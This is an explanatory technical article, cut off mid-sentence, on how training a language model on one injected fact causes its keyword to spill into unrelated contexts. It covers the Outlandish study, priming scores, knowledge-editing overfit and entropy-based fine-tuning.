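# Priming and spillover when a language model learns a single new fact

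## What it means for a model to learn one fact, and what counts as spillover

Training a language model on a new fact also changes its predictions about things unrelated to that fact. In the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a short, deliberately odd text about hurricanes, which ended with the claim that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion" (a bright orange-red). Afterwards the model gave vermilion as a color of sand, human skin and polluted water, although the text contained no claims about any of these. It wrote, for example, that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

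The statement about joy is an injected fact, which researchers add to a model's training data to study its effects. "Vermilion" is its keyword, the word that carries the new information. Spillover is any change in the model's predictions outside the contexts where the new fact applies. The example shows a form of spillover called priming, in which the keyword becomes more likely in contexts where it does not belong. Sun and colleagues treat priming as one way models come to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. Priming matters to anyone who wants to update a trained model without damaging what it already gets right.

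### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, its context, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these numbers logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and their total has no particular meaning, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

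p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and surprise rises as the probability falls. Entropy is the average surprise over the whole distribution, with each token weighted by its probability. It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when the probability is spread across many tokens.

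For example, suppose an invented model has a vocabulary of only four colors and receives the context "Joy is most often associated with the color". The last column is for the training step described below.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Surprise | Error signal if the training text has "vermilion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 6.8 | 0.902 | 0.10 | −0.902 |
| gold | 4.2 | 0.067 | 2.70 | −0.067 |
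| red | 3.4 | 0.030 | 3.50 | −0.030 |
| vermilion | 0.0 | 0.001 | 6.90 | +0.999 |

The entropy is about 0.39, which is low because the model gives yellow a very high probability. If a different model gave a thousand colors equal probability, vermilion would again have a probability of 0.001 and a surprise of 6.9, but the entropy would also be 6.9. The entropies differ because only the first model already strongly favored one answer.

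### One gradient step

During training the model processes text whose next token is known at every position. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the surprise of the actual next token, averaged over the positions in the text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each of the model's weights, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. A gradient step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single token:

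new weights = old weights + η × gradient of log p(correct token | context)

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, write this gradient at the network's output as the correct token minus the predicted distribution, where "the correct token" is a list with a 1 at that token and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient pushes vermilion up by 0.999 and yellow down by 0.902, and it hardly moves red (last column of the table). If training could add these numbers directly to the logits, one step would raise vermilion from 0.1 percent to about 0.6 percent and lower yellow from 90 percent to about 79.

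In the thousand-color model, vermilion gets the same upward push, but the downward push is split among the other 999 colors, at 0.001 each. If a model already gave vermilion a probability of 0.95, the upward push would be only 0.05. The error signal is therefore small for words the model gave a high probability and large for a word that clashes with a confident prediction.

Training can change the logits only by changing the weights that produce them, and different contexts share those weights. Ren and colleagues divide the model into a backbone, which turns the context into a list of numbers (the hidden representation), and a readout, the final matrix that turns this list into logits. The readout has one row of weights per token. The row for "vermilion" produces that token's logit after every context, whether the sentence is about joy, sand or a national flag. All contexts share the backbone's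 weights too. Nothing in the training procedure confines an update to one sentence, though its effect on a remote context may be close to zero. The size of the effect depends largely on how similar the trained context and the other context are to the network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) defines this similarity using the model's gradients.

The loss does not rule out spillover either. It measures how well the model predicts the tokens in the training texts, not whether the model has learned a fact. It falls when vermilion becomes more likely after the sentence about joy, and it has no term for sand unless another text in the same batch mentions sand. A broad change that makes vermilion more likely after any phrase about color lowers the loss on the injected text, just as a change tied to joy does.

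Without shared weights, a model trained on one wording of a fact could not handle any other wording, so the sharing is not a defect.

### Training on a fact and putting it in the prompt

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Continued pretraining extends this later, usually on new documents. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower collection chosen for some purpose, and in instruction fine-tuning that collection consists of requests paired with good answers. Sun and colleagues tested both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. In each, they replaced one of the eight samples in a training batch with the text containing the new fact. The other seven came from Wikipedia for continued pretraining or from Alpaca, a set of queries and responses, for instruction fine-tuning. The model minimized next-token loss in both settings,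 which differed mainly in the material around the injected fact. They also trained the model on each text many times, for 20 to 40 consecutive steps in the main experiments, so "learning one fact" here is closer to repeated practice than to a single reading.

A user can also type the fact into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The fact then influences the model's answers only while it is in the context, whereas a fact stored in the weights is present in every later conversation with that model.

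Sun and colleagues compared training a model on a text with putting the same text in a prompt. The prompt stated that the story was true and that "numerous strange consequences can be drawn" from it, and ended with an unrelated sentence opening. After training, the keyword's prior improbability predicted how much priming occurred. With prompting, this relationship was much weaker, though still somewhat visible for a few keywords such as "electrician".

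The comparison is imperfect. The prompt openly asked for strange consequences, which ordinary training text doesn't do, and a weaker relationship between improbability and priming doesn't mean that priming was absent. Still, the comparison gives some reason not to assume that a fact placed in a prompt will affect a model in the same way as a fact trained into its weights.

### Four outcomes of an update

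Training a model on the claim about joy and vermilion could change its predictions in several ways, only some of which are a problem.

One possible effect of learning a fact is wanted generalization. If joy really did go with vermilion, a model that learned this should complete "For a card that expresses joy, the printer chose ink in the color" with "vermilion" more often than before. This does not count as spillover, because the fact applies in that context.

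Priming can change probabilities in the same way as useful generalization. The probability of "vermilion" also rises after "The color of sand typically is", perhaps by the same factor, and the only difference is that a claim about joy has no bearing on sand. Deciding which contexts a fact bears on requires a judgment about meaning, which the training procedure doesn't involve. Sun and colleagues also use "priming" for some of the good cases, calling the effect desirable when it enables generalization and undesirable when it causes hallucination. The two are easy to distinguish for a fact about the color of joy, but it would be harder for a report that industrial waste had turned one river vermilion, because a slightly higher probability of "vermilion" for polluted water in general might be reasonable.

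An update can also make the model lose an old fact. Before training, the model completed the sentence about sand with "gray", and afterwards it no longer does. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, this often happened together with priming, as the keyword replaced answers that the model had previously given with high certainty. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when the keyword becomes more likely, other words must become less likely. But priming can happen without the loss of an old fact, and the reverse is also possible. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has become a hundred times likelier, while the probability of "gray" has barely fallen. Or "brown" could replace "gray" without "vermilion" becoming any likelier.

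Ren and colleagues count any drop in the log probability of an existing prediction as a negative interaction. Researchers usually discuss such drops as forgetting. The drop can come from a "collision", in which one or a few updates conflict strongly with an existing prediction and sharply lower its probability, or from "erosion", in which many weak conflicts add up over training. A single surprising fact seems likely to cause a collision, though a text that the model sees dozens of times could plausibly cause both.

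The broadest kind of damage is a general loss of ability, where the model gets worse at predicting all sorts of text, including encyclopedia articles that have nothing to do with colors or feelings. Sun and colleagues checked for this by measuring next-word prediction on Wikipedia when they tested one of their remedies for priming. This check catches broad damage but can easily miss priming. A model that calls sand vermilion could still do well on it, because very few sentences in an encyclopedia depend on the color of sand.

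### Where the word "priming" comes from

Sun and colleagues took the term "priming" from experimental psychology. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, writes that it has generally meant that an event or action makes later, associated responses easier. In a classic demonstration, reported by Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, twelve high-school students saw two strings of letters at a time and pressed a "yes" key if both were real words. They took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as bread and butter, and 940 for unassociated pairs such as bread and doctor. Meyer and Schvaneveldt called this "facilitation"; the name "semantic priming" came later. Schacter and colleagues (1990), in *Priming of Nonverbal Information and the Nature of Implicit Memory*, describe another kind, repetition priming,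 as better performance on items that a person has studied before, often without any conscious memory of having studied them.

These experiments mostly measure speed or accuracy, whereas the language-model version concerns which word the model produces. A closer human parallel is the experiment in *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* (Playfoot and Burysek, 2024). People who had just answered "umbrella" to the cue "parasol" were more likely to answer "rain" to the next cue, "acid". The effect did not appear when at least two other cues came in between, whereas a change to a model's weights lasts until further training alters it. Molden mentions kinds of priming that last minutes or even days, in which the earlier event alters what memory stores, and those may be the better comparison.

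Psychology's replication disputes over priming are mostly irrelevant here. *Priming of Social Distance?*, a 2012 report of failed replications, calls the word-recognition effect (reading "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse") unquestionably robust. The disputes concern bolder claims about incidental cues and social behavior. In any case, evidence for priming in language models has to come from experiments on language models.

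The term is more confusing within AI research, because many studies of "priming" in language models involve no training. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave models a complete sentence followed by the start of another, such as "The student sent the". When the first sentence had the form "gave a toy to a man", the models more often finished the second in the same form, with the recipient after "to". Pucci and colleagues also cite work in which related words earlier in the prompt shift a model's predictions. These effects come from the context while the model's weights stay fixed, so removing the earlier text restores the original predictions exactly. The model trained on vermilion has changed weights, so its predictions stay changed even when the training text is not in the prompt.

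## Measuring spillover from a single injected text

The vermilion text is only one case, so it can't show how large priming usually is or what it depends on. To find out, Sun and colleagues needed many texts that differ in content but share the same few keywords, and a numerical measure of how far each keyword had spread. They called their dataset Outlandish. The earlier workshop paper *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) used a dataset of the same name to study how long injected facts survive further training, and found that facts in conflict with common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps.

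### The Outlandish texts

Outlandish has 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords from four themes: colors (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti).

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the texts. For each one, the researchers described the kind of text they wanted and gave the model three nouns, with the keyword last (for example, "hurricane", "lullaby" and "vermilion"). They told it to avoid plurals and possessives of these nouns and to save the keyword for the last sentence. In the published samples, the keyword is the last word, so everything before it is context for predicting it.

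Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories. The categories run roughly from plain truth to word salad.

| Category | Content |
|---|---|
| Real facts | True statements about all three nouns |
| Succinct real facts | The same, in short and simple sentences |
| Boring story | A deliberately dull story that uses the keyword truthfully |
| Rambling story | Aimless talk that uses the keyword truthfully |
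| Encyclopedia-style story | An article about an invented discovery |
| Story with many characters | A crowd of characters and objects, with an unnatural use of the keyword |
| Exaggerated story from a friend | A stock opening about a friend's odd book or trip to another planet, then a strange claim |
| Fantastical story | Nonsense associations and nonsense characters |
| Novel context | A tale from a faraway land, then "In this strange land," and a strange claim |
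| Falsehood | A matter-of-fact article that contradicts known facts |
| Random | The words of a fantastical story in scrambled order |

One succinct real fact, for instance, ends with "Most states require a bachelor degree to become a teacher." A text from the falsehood category describes a compass as a device for measuring the temperature of a geyser, with a needle that settles toward "the nearest haggis". A scrambled text ends with "where echoed failed lullaby the hurricane vermilion".

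Texts that share a keyword are comparable because they have the same baseline. Before training, a given model assigns "vermilion" a fixed probability after "The color of sand typically is", and that probability is the baseline for all 110 vermilion texts. If one of them produces much more priming than another, the likely cause is the wording around the keyword. Comparing a vermilion text with a teacher text is riskier, because "teacher" is a far more common word and has a different baseline.

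Sun and colleagues used only twelve keywords, which they picked arbitrarily. They also acknowledge that 1,320 texts cover little of the variety of English. None of the keywords is a person's name, a date or a number, although many facts that someone might want to update in a model involve these.

### Training on one text at a time

One run of the experiment has four steps:

1. Record the keyword's probability at its place in the text, and its probability after each thematic prefix (an unrelated sentence opening that calls for the same kind of word).
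2. Train the model with the new text as one of the eight examples in each batch, for 20 consecutive batches of Alpaca or 40 of Wikipedia.
3. Record the same probabilities again.
4. Return to the original model and start over with the next text.

Sun and colleagues used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a constant learning rate of 0.00005. In an Alpaca run, the model processes the new text 20 times and other examples 140 times, so the text makes up a far larger share of the training than a single document ordinarily would. The 40 batches of Wikipedia were more than necessary, since the main result also appeared after 20.

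The researchers tested three families of models. From Google's PaLM 2 family, they used two sizes, XS and S, and an instruction-tuned version called FLAN. They also tested Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, which have about two billion and seven billion weights. *How new data pollutes LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, a workshop version of the study, identifies the Llama model as Llama 2. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

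A full pass through Outlandish takes 1,320 separate runs, and Sun and colleagues made one under each of ten conditions. To save computing time, they ran several other experiments on only four of the keywords (vermilion, electrician, Tajikistan and haggis), or 440 texts. These experiments include the sampling check and the comparison between themes described below, and the tests of remedies.

### The two scores

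The priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training, in contexts where the new fact has no bearing:

priming score = average over thematic prefixes of [ P_after(keyword | prefix) / P_before(keyword | prefix) ]

The memorization score is the same ratio in the injected text itself:

memorization score = P_after(keyword | own context) / P_before(keyword | own context)

A score of 1 means that nothing changed. Researchers need both scores because a text that produces no priming may be one the model did not learn.

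The memorization score has a ceiling because no probability can exceed 1. A keyword that starts at a probability of 0.1 can rise at most tenfold, while one that starts at 0.00001 can rise up to 100,000-fold. Two texts can therefore have very different memorization scores even if the model ends up predicting both keywords almost perfectly. The ceiling matters when researchers relate either score to the keyword probability, as the next section does.

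The priming score has a different weakness, which comes from averaging ratios. Suppose that a model learns the claim about joy and vermilion, and that three thematic prefixes give these invented results:

| Thematic prefix | Probability of "vermilion" before (percent) | After (percent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of sand typically is | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| The color of polluted water is | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
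| The color of human skin is | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The priming score is (100 + 2 + 1) / 3, or about 34, which is far from the ratio for any of the three prefixes. The geometric mean, the cube root of 100 × 2 × 1, is about 6. Averaging the probabilities before dividing gives a ratio of only 1.6, because most of the probability comes from the prefix about skin, where it did not change.

These summaries are all valid, but they measure different things. The arithmetic mean is sensitive to a single prefix with an extreme ratio, and extreme ratios arise most easily when the keyword's initial probability was close to zero. Sun and colleagues mostly analyze the logarithm of the priming score, which keeps a few extreme texts from dominating a comparison across the dataset. But they take the logarithm after averaging over the prefixes, so one extreme prefix can still dominate the score for a single text.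 It would help if replications reported the ratio for each prefix, or at least the geometric mean alongside the score.

The table also shows that a probability can remain tiny even when the ratio is large. "Vermilion" became a hundred times more likely as the color of sand, but its probability as the next word was still only one in a thousand. A rise from 30 to 60 percent would matter far more to a user, although its ratio is only 2.

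For this reason Sun and colleagues also counted how often the keyword appeared in text that PaLM 2 generated. They had the model continue the thematic prefixes for ten tokens, sampling each token from the model's probabilities. The increases in probability did correspond to more frequent appearances. This check also catches keywords that appear later in the continuation, which the priming score misses because it covers only the word directly after the prefix. For example, the model's answer about polluted water began with "often a muddy brown" and included vermilion several words later.

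Both measurements miss some kinds of spillover. If a model started to call sand scarlet after learning about vermilion, the priming score would stay at 1, because it counts only the exact keyword. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions include synonyms and broader terms. The formulas also treat the keyword as one token, but a model's vocabulary may split a rare word such as "vermilion" into several. Anyone replicating the work would have to decide whether to score only the first token or multiply the probabilities of all of them.

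The seven other examples in each batch also change the model, so the before-and-after ratio includes their effect. A run with no injected text would show how large that effect is. The Outlandish texts with ordinary true statements partly serve as this control, since the model trains on them in the same way, alongside the same kind of examples.

### How far priming reaches across themes

In the main experiments, the thematic prefixes matched the keyword's theme, so the researchers tested a color word on prefixes about color. They also tested keywords on prefixes from other themes, for example checking whether "vermilion" became more frequent after a prefix that calls for a country or a job. Priming was much weaker across themes but still present. They measured this, too, by counting keywords in text sampled from PaLM 2.

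So the update does not make the keyword more likely by the same amount everywhere. The result is still a bit surprising, because a color is hardly a possible answer to a question about someone's job. Counting appearances can also miss large increases in such contexts, since a word that starts at a probability of one in a billion can become a thousand times more likely and still never appear in a realistically sized sample. The gap between same-theme and other-theme prefixes might therefore be smaller in probability ratios than in word counts, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell.

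### Older measures from knowledge editing

Researchers in knowledge editing had studied unwanted changes of this kind before Sun and colleagues did. Knowledge editors try to change one specific fact in a trained model, often by calculating a small change to a few weight matrices. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Microsoft, "founded by" and Bill Gates. An edit replaces the object with a new one, called the edit target. In a common example, the target is Steve Jobs. It is deliberately false so that researchers can easily tell whether the model's answer came from the edit.

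CounterFact is a standard set of such edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes each record as containing a false statement to insert, paraphrase prompts that test whether the edit carries over to new wordings, and neighborhood prompts that test whether unrelated facts stay intact. Sun and colleagues ran the first 100 CounterFact statements on suitable subjects, mostly places and jobs, through their own training procedure. The statements covered a narrower range than Outlandish in both language and the amount of priming they caused, as expected for short false sentences of a single form. This makes CounterFact poorly suited to finding the features of a text that predict priming.

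Model-editing researchers call the preservation of unrelated knowledge locality, or specificity. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual ways of scoring it. One checks whether the edited model still produces a reference answer to an unrelated question. The other checks whether the model still assigns the old answer a higher probability than the edit target.

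Liu and colleagues criticize both tests. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 unrelated questions from a common benchmark before any edit, and its answers agreed with the reference answers only about a third of the time. Of those that agreed, only about 0.5 percent passed the strict word-for-word test, which would reject "MIT" where the reference has the full name. The comparison with the edit target is too lenient. For sand, it would detect no damage if the probability of "vermilion" rose from almost nothing to 30 percent, as long as "gray" stayed at 31.

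They propose comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit. Their baseline is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL = Σ P_before(i) × log( P_before(i) / P_after(i) )

The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is zero if nothing changed. Like the priming score, the KL divergence needs no reference answers, but the two can rank the same changes in opposite order. Suppose a model completes the sentence about sand with "gray" at 90 percent, "brown" at 9.99 and "vermilion" at 0.01. If "vermilion" rises to 1 percent while the other two shrink proportionally, the priming ratio for "vermilion" is 100 and the KL divergence is about 0.01. If "gray" instead loses 30 percentage points to "brown", the priming ratio is exactly 1 and the divergence is about 0.23. The priming score is better for tracking a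 particular word, while the KL divergence is better for detecting damage of any kind, though it doesn't show where the damage came from.

In model editing, portability refers to whether an edit carries through to facts that follow from it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, give the example of a prompt about the position held by a person's father. To complete it, the model has to identify the father and then retrieve his position. A good edit has both high portability and high locality.

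Sun and colleagues also compared priming with "locality" and "portability", two terms they adapted to free-flowing text. Their locality is the rise in the keyword's probability in an Outlandish text after the model has trained on a rewrite of that text. Their portability is the same, except that the rewrite moves the final sentence, which contains the keyword, to the front. Both measure how well a fact carries over to a different wording, whereas locality ordinarily refers to leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

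They found that priming correlates with both. This suggests that texts which spread their keyword to unrelated contexts also tend to transfer well across wordings, which would make it hard to get the transfer without the spread. But part of the correlation could arise simply because a keyword that starts with a very low probability has more room to rise in a reworded text, just as it does in the memorization score. The correlation also gives no evidence that a model with a low priming score would do well on an editor's test of locality.

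### Editing overfit

The concept closest to priming in this older literature is editing overfit, a term from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). It describes an edited model that gives the edit target an unusually high probability on questions involving the edit's subject or relation, even when the correct answer is unrelated to the target. For example, after the edit about Microsoft, the model can answer "Steve Jobs" when asked "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?"

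Zhang and colleagues first measured this on GPT-J, a 2021 model, using ROME, an editing method that stores a fact by making a calculated change to a single weight matrix. On questions that required a second step of reasoning, the edit raised the average probability of the edit target from 0.27 to 41.03 percent. It also raised the average probability of the correct answer from about 5 to 18 percent. But the correct answer was more probable than the edit target on only 35 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent before the edit.

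They then built a benchmark called EVOKE to see which parts of a question trigger the effect. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J assigns to the edit target. Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient training on the edit, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

| Model | Two-step question ("Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?") | Same subject ("When was Microsoft founded?") | Same relation ("Who is the founder of Amazon?") |
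|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.51 | 37.5 | 56.46 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 54.15 | 2.51 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 33.45 | 0.95 |

The last column, where the relation stays the same and the subject changes, comes closest to the vermilion case, in which the color given for joy was also given for sand. ROME and MEMIT hardly spread the target to other subjects, while fine-tuning spreads it more in this column than in any other. Fine-tuning is also the method most like that of Sun and colleagues, so the two studies are reasonably consistent. The comparison is loose, however, because the editing methods focus on making the target likely after one short prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on every token of a longer text and mixed in seven other examples.

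Two other methods in the study, one of them a restrained form of fine-tuning, overfit much less on several tests. Zhang and colleagues give this little weight because the same methods often failed to make the model answer reworded versions of the edited question. An edit that the model has barely learned will cause little spillover.

ROME and MEMIT spread the target mainly through the subject, and Ye and colleagues offer a reason for MEMIT. MEMIT changes what the model retrieves when it processes the word "Microsoft", so that the question about the founder yields the new answer. This change fits the intended rule about Microsoft's founder, but it equally fits a cruder rule, "whenever Microsoft appears, answer Steve Jobs".

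The edits also make models far more confident in the edited facts than models normally are in facts they know. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports average probabilities of 98 to 99 percent for edited facts. Three unedited models, GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, recalled facts they already knew with average probabilities between 39 and 52 percent. The paper describes this as overfitting and suggests that it may contribute to the loss of general ability when researchers make many edits in a row, a different situation from injecting a single fact.

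Editing overfit persists in newer models. Ye and colleagues repeated the EVOKE tests on models that include Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and counted how often the edit target beat the correct answer. On questions about the same subject, this happened in 57, 51 and 67 percent of cases for these three models after editing with ROME, compared with 2 to 6 percent before editing. Fine-tuning again caused the error on questions about the same relation as well, at a rate of 92 percent for Llama.

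Part of the problem seems to be the learning rate. ROME, MEMIT and many methods derived from them use a very high rate of 0.5 when they search for the internal representation of the new fact. Lowering it to 0.01 in MEMIT reduced overfitting on every test. This also worked better than an elaborate set of constraints that Zhang and colleagues designed for the same purpose in 2024.

Ye and colleagues also found that the edited models did much better in conversation than in these tests. EVOKE measures the probability of an answer directly after a prompt, whereas a chat model can reason its way to an answer over several sentences. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B the two-step questions as ordinary chat messages, the ROME-edited model scored an average of 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. Another language model scored the answers, and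 its scores agreed closely with human ratings. About 57 percent of the edited model's answers received full marks and 24 percent received none.

This makes editing overfit look less serious than it did in 2024, at least for questions whose answers depend on the new fact. The chat test did not cover questions whose answers should not depend on the new fact, such as "When was Microsoft founded?", so it is unclear how much of that spillover a user would notice. It is also unclear how much priming a user would notice, because Sun and colleagues measured it with sentence openings rather than questions in a conversation.

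## How the surprise of the new word predicts the size of the spillover

Some Outlandish texts caused a great deal of priming and others caused almost none. To see whether they could tell the two apart before training, Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text and checked how well each one correlated with the logarithm of the later priming score. Some measurements described the text itself, such as its length and readability. Others described how the model handled the text, such as its loss over the whole passage and the entropy and probability at the keyword's position.

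Keyword probability, the probability the model gives the keyword in the new text before training on it, correlated most consistently with spillover. The lower it was, the more the keyword spread. Sun and colleagues first used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. They got very similar results with the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, so a few extreme texts can't account for the relationship.

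Priming also has a rough threshold: texts whose keyword had a probability above about 0.001 (a surprise of 6.9) caused very little of it, while texts with less probable keywords did cause it. Sun and colleagues found this threshold in their results, and no theory predicts it, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. A developer could still use it to check a document before deciding whether to train on it, because measuring keyword probability takes one pass through the text and no training.

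Keyword probability has an advantage over some of the other measurements because the priming score follows only one word. A measurement of that word naturally predicts the score better than an average over the whole text. An odd name in the first sentence might also spread to other contexts, but the score would not register it, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the text is harmless. In Outlandish, the researchers knew which word to measure because they had put it there. With an ordinary document, someone would have to decide which words to check.

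### Why the baseline can't produce the correlation

A rare word can easily reach a high priming score because its baseline is low, and it also tends to have a low probability wherever it appears. Pooling texts with different keywords could therefore produce a correlation between surprise and priming, even if every text raised the probability of its keyword by the same amount.

Texts that share a keyword also share a baseline, so differences in baseline can't explain differences in their ratios. Suppose that before training, the model gives "vermilion" a probability of 0.001 percent as the color of sand. After training on a text where the keyword was fairly likely, that probability is 0.002 percent, a ratio of 2. After training on a text where the keyword was very unlikely, it is 0.1 percent, a ratio of 100. The ratios differ only because the probabilities after training differ. Sun and colleagues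 plotted each of the twelve keywords separately for this reason, and the relationship held across them.

The formula for the priming score also doesn't include the keyword's probability in the injected text. The memorization score divides by that probability, so it automatically rises when the probability is low.

Texts with improbable keywords are often strange in other ways, with false claims, invented creatures or broken grammar, and one of these might cause the priming rather than the improbable keyword. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting some texts to make the keyword less surprising, and priming fell.

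### How well the result holds up

The relationship appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, although they differ in design, training procedure and training data. It held for both sizes of PaLM 2 and the instruction-tuned FLAN version, and with either Alpaca or Wikipedia as the surrounding material.

Sun and colleagues also tried spacing the new text out, showing it once every *K* batches, with *K* from 1 to 50. They used the smaller PaLM 2 model and Alpaca. At a spacing of 50, the new text is one example in 400. The relationship between keyword probability and priming remained clear throughout this range. With the text in every twentieth batch, the relationship appeared after three presentations. The result therefore does not depend on the heavy repetition of the main experiments, although the priming may have been smaller after three presentations than after twenty.

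In another experiment, each training batch contained two Outlandish texts from different themes, such as a color and a job. For both texts, the keyword's surprise still predicted the amount of priming, and that amount did not differ significantly from the priming caused by a single text. This is a first test with only two facts. Two texts about colors might interfere with each other more, since both keywords would compete for the same prefixes.

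These checks cover a good range of training conditions, but they all come from one research group and reuse the same dataset. The tests with three presentations and with two facts used only four of the twelve keywords. If something about those keywords or about Gemini's writing style helps produce the correlation, it probably does so in every test.

No one appears to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026, and the result is hard to predict. A stronger model predicts most text better, so fewer words should fall below the threshold. But it may also be more confident about the facts it has learned, which would lead it to assign a lower probability to a false statement.

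*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) is the closest recent work, but it studies behavioral traits rather than facts. It induces one trait in models including Qwen3.5-9B, measures how their other traits change, and compares several ways of predicting this spillover from fine-tuning. The best predictor was the result of the same experiment on different models, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual spillover. This suggests that spillover can follow similar patterns in different models, but the study did not test whether surprise predicts its size.

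### When the text is only in the prompt

The relationship between keyword probability and priming was much weaker when the text was only in a prompt. This is a little surprising, because some researchers think a model adapts to its prompt through something like an internal version of gradient descent. If so, an unexpected word in the prompt should also have a larger effect than an expected one.

There is some evidence from sentence structure that surprise predicts the size of the spillover. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues (2025) used evidence from verb preferences to argue that learning in the prompt is error-driven. English speakers can say "gave the man a toy" or "gave a toy to the man", and each verb occurs more often in one form than in the other. If a model learns from errors within the prompt, it should repeat a form more strongly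 after seeing it with a verb that usually takes the other form.

The two findings can both be right, because repeating a sentence structure is different from using "vermilion" to describe sand. Sun and colleagues requested strange consequences in their prompt, and this may also have blurred the differences between texts.

How closely the effects of a prompt match those of training may also depend on the model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the effects of examples in the prompt predicted the spillover from fine-tuning much better for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B than for the instruction-tuned version. A developer therefore can't assume that testing examples in the prompt is enough to forecast the effects of training.

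### Does spillover keep rising with surprise?

The group's earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, found that gibberish does not cause much priming, even though hardly any word in a scrambled sentence is predictable. This suggests that priming does not simply grow with surprise.

That study used five long false claims, each with four to six odd keywords. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth "79 million years ago" on a space toilet. Each claim also had a mundane version, which used the same keywords in sensible sentences, and a scrambled version, which kept the opening and jumbled the rest. In the mundane version about mammals, they arose on Earth "earlier than 79 million years ago".

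After training on the false version, the eight-billion-weight model answered 79 to unrelated questions about mammals, including how fast they run and how far they travel. The mundane and scrambled versions caused significantly less priming, and the model forgot both sooner than the false version. The researchers compare this to psychology's hump-shaped Wundt curve, on which people learn best from events that are neither too familiar nor too strange.

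The evidence for a peak in priming is thin. The reported test covers one claim and three prefixes, and it compares types of text rather than levels of keyword probability. A number is also a poor choice of keyword, because many numbers could come before "million years ago" and "79" may be about equally unexpected in the false and the mundane sentence. If the model learned the scrambled text less firmly, we would expect weaker priming from it anyway.

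However, the later study doesn't rule out a peak. Only ten of the 110 texts for each keyword are scrambled, so the overall correlation could still be strong if priming rose steadily across the other hundred and dropped for those ten. The two studies are compatible if priming rises with surprise over most of the range and falls when the text stops making sense. A direct test would compare scrambled and coherent texts with the same keyword and keyword probability.

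### Improbable words and confident models

False and scrambled texts both contain improbable words, but probably for different reasons. The keyword in a false statement is often improbable because the model assigns a high probability to another word. In scrambled text, the model spreads probability over many possible next words, so every word is improbable. The four-color and thousand-color models in the first section differ in the same way.

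Entropy separates these cases, and it was one of the eight measurements Sun and colleagues tried. It predicted priming less consistently than keyword probability did, but it could still matter among words that are equally improbable. Low entropy usually means that the model already gives the right word a high probability and has little to learn, so entropy alone would be a poor predictor whether or not it matters among those words.

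The available studies on this question trained models on many examples and measured lost knowledge or ability rather than priming, so they are only indirect evidence about learning a single fact.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confident conflict" for a training token to which the model assigns a low probability while confidently predicting a different token. In the paper's example, the training text has "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Such tokens in the paper's data were often specific names, rare technical terms or plain errors.

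They first fine-tuned a model on mathematics but excluded from the loss any token in the lowest 15 percent for both entropy and probability. These tokens remained in the context, but the model was not trained to predict them. This nearly eliminated the damage to its general abilities.

Leaving tokens out can hurt performance. In a related test, Diao and colleagues left out the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. This also prevented forgetting, but the model's average score in mathematics fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6 after it. Some of those tokens apparently contained what the model was supposed to learn.

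They therefore developed a softer method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which multiplies the loss at each position by a weight based on entropy:

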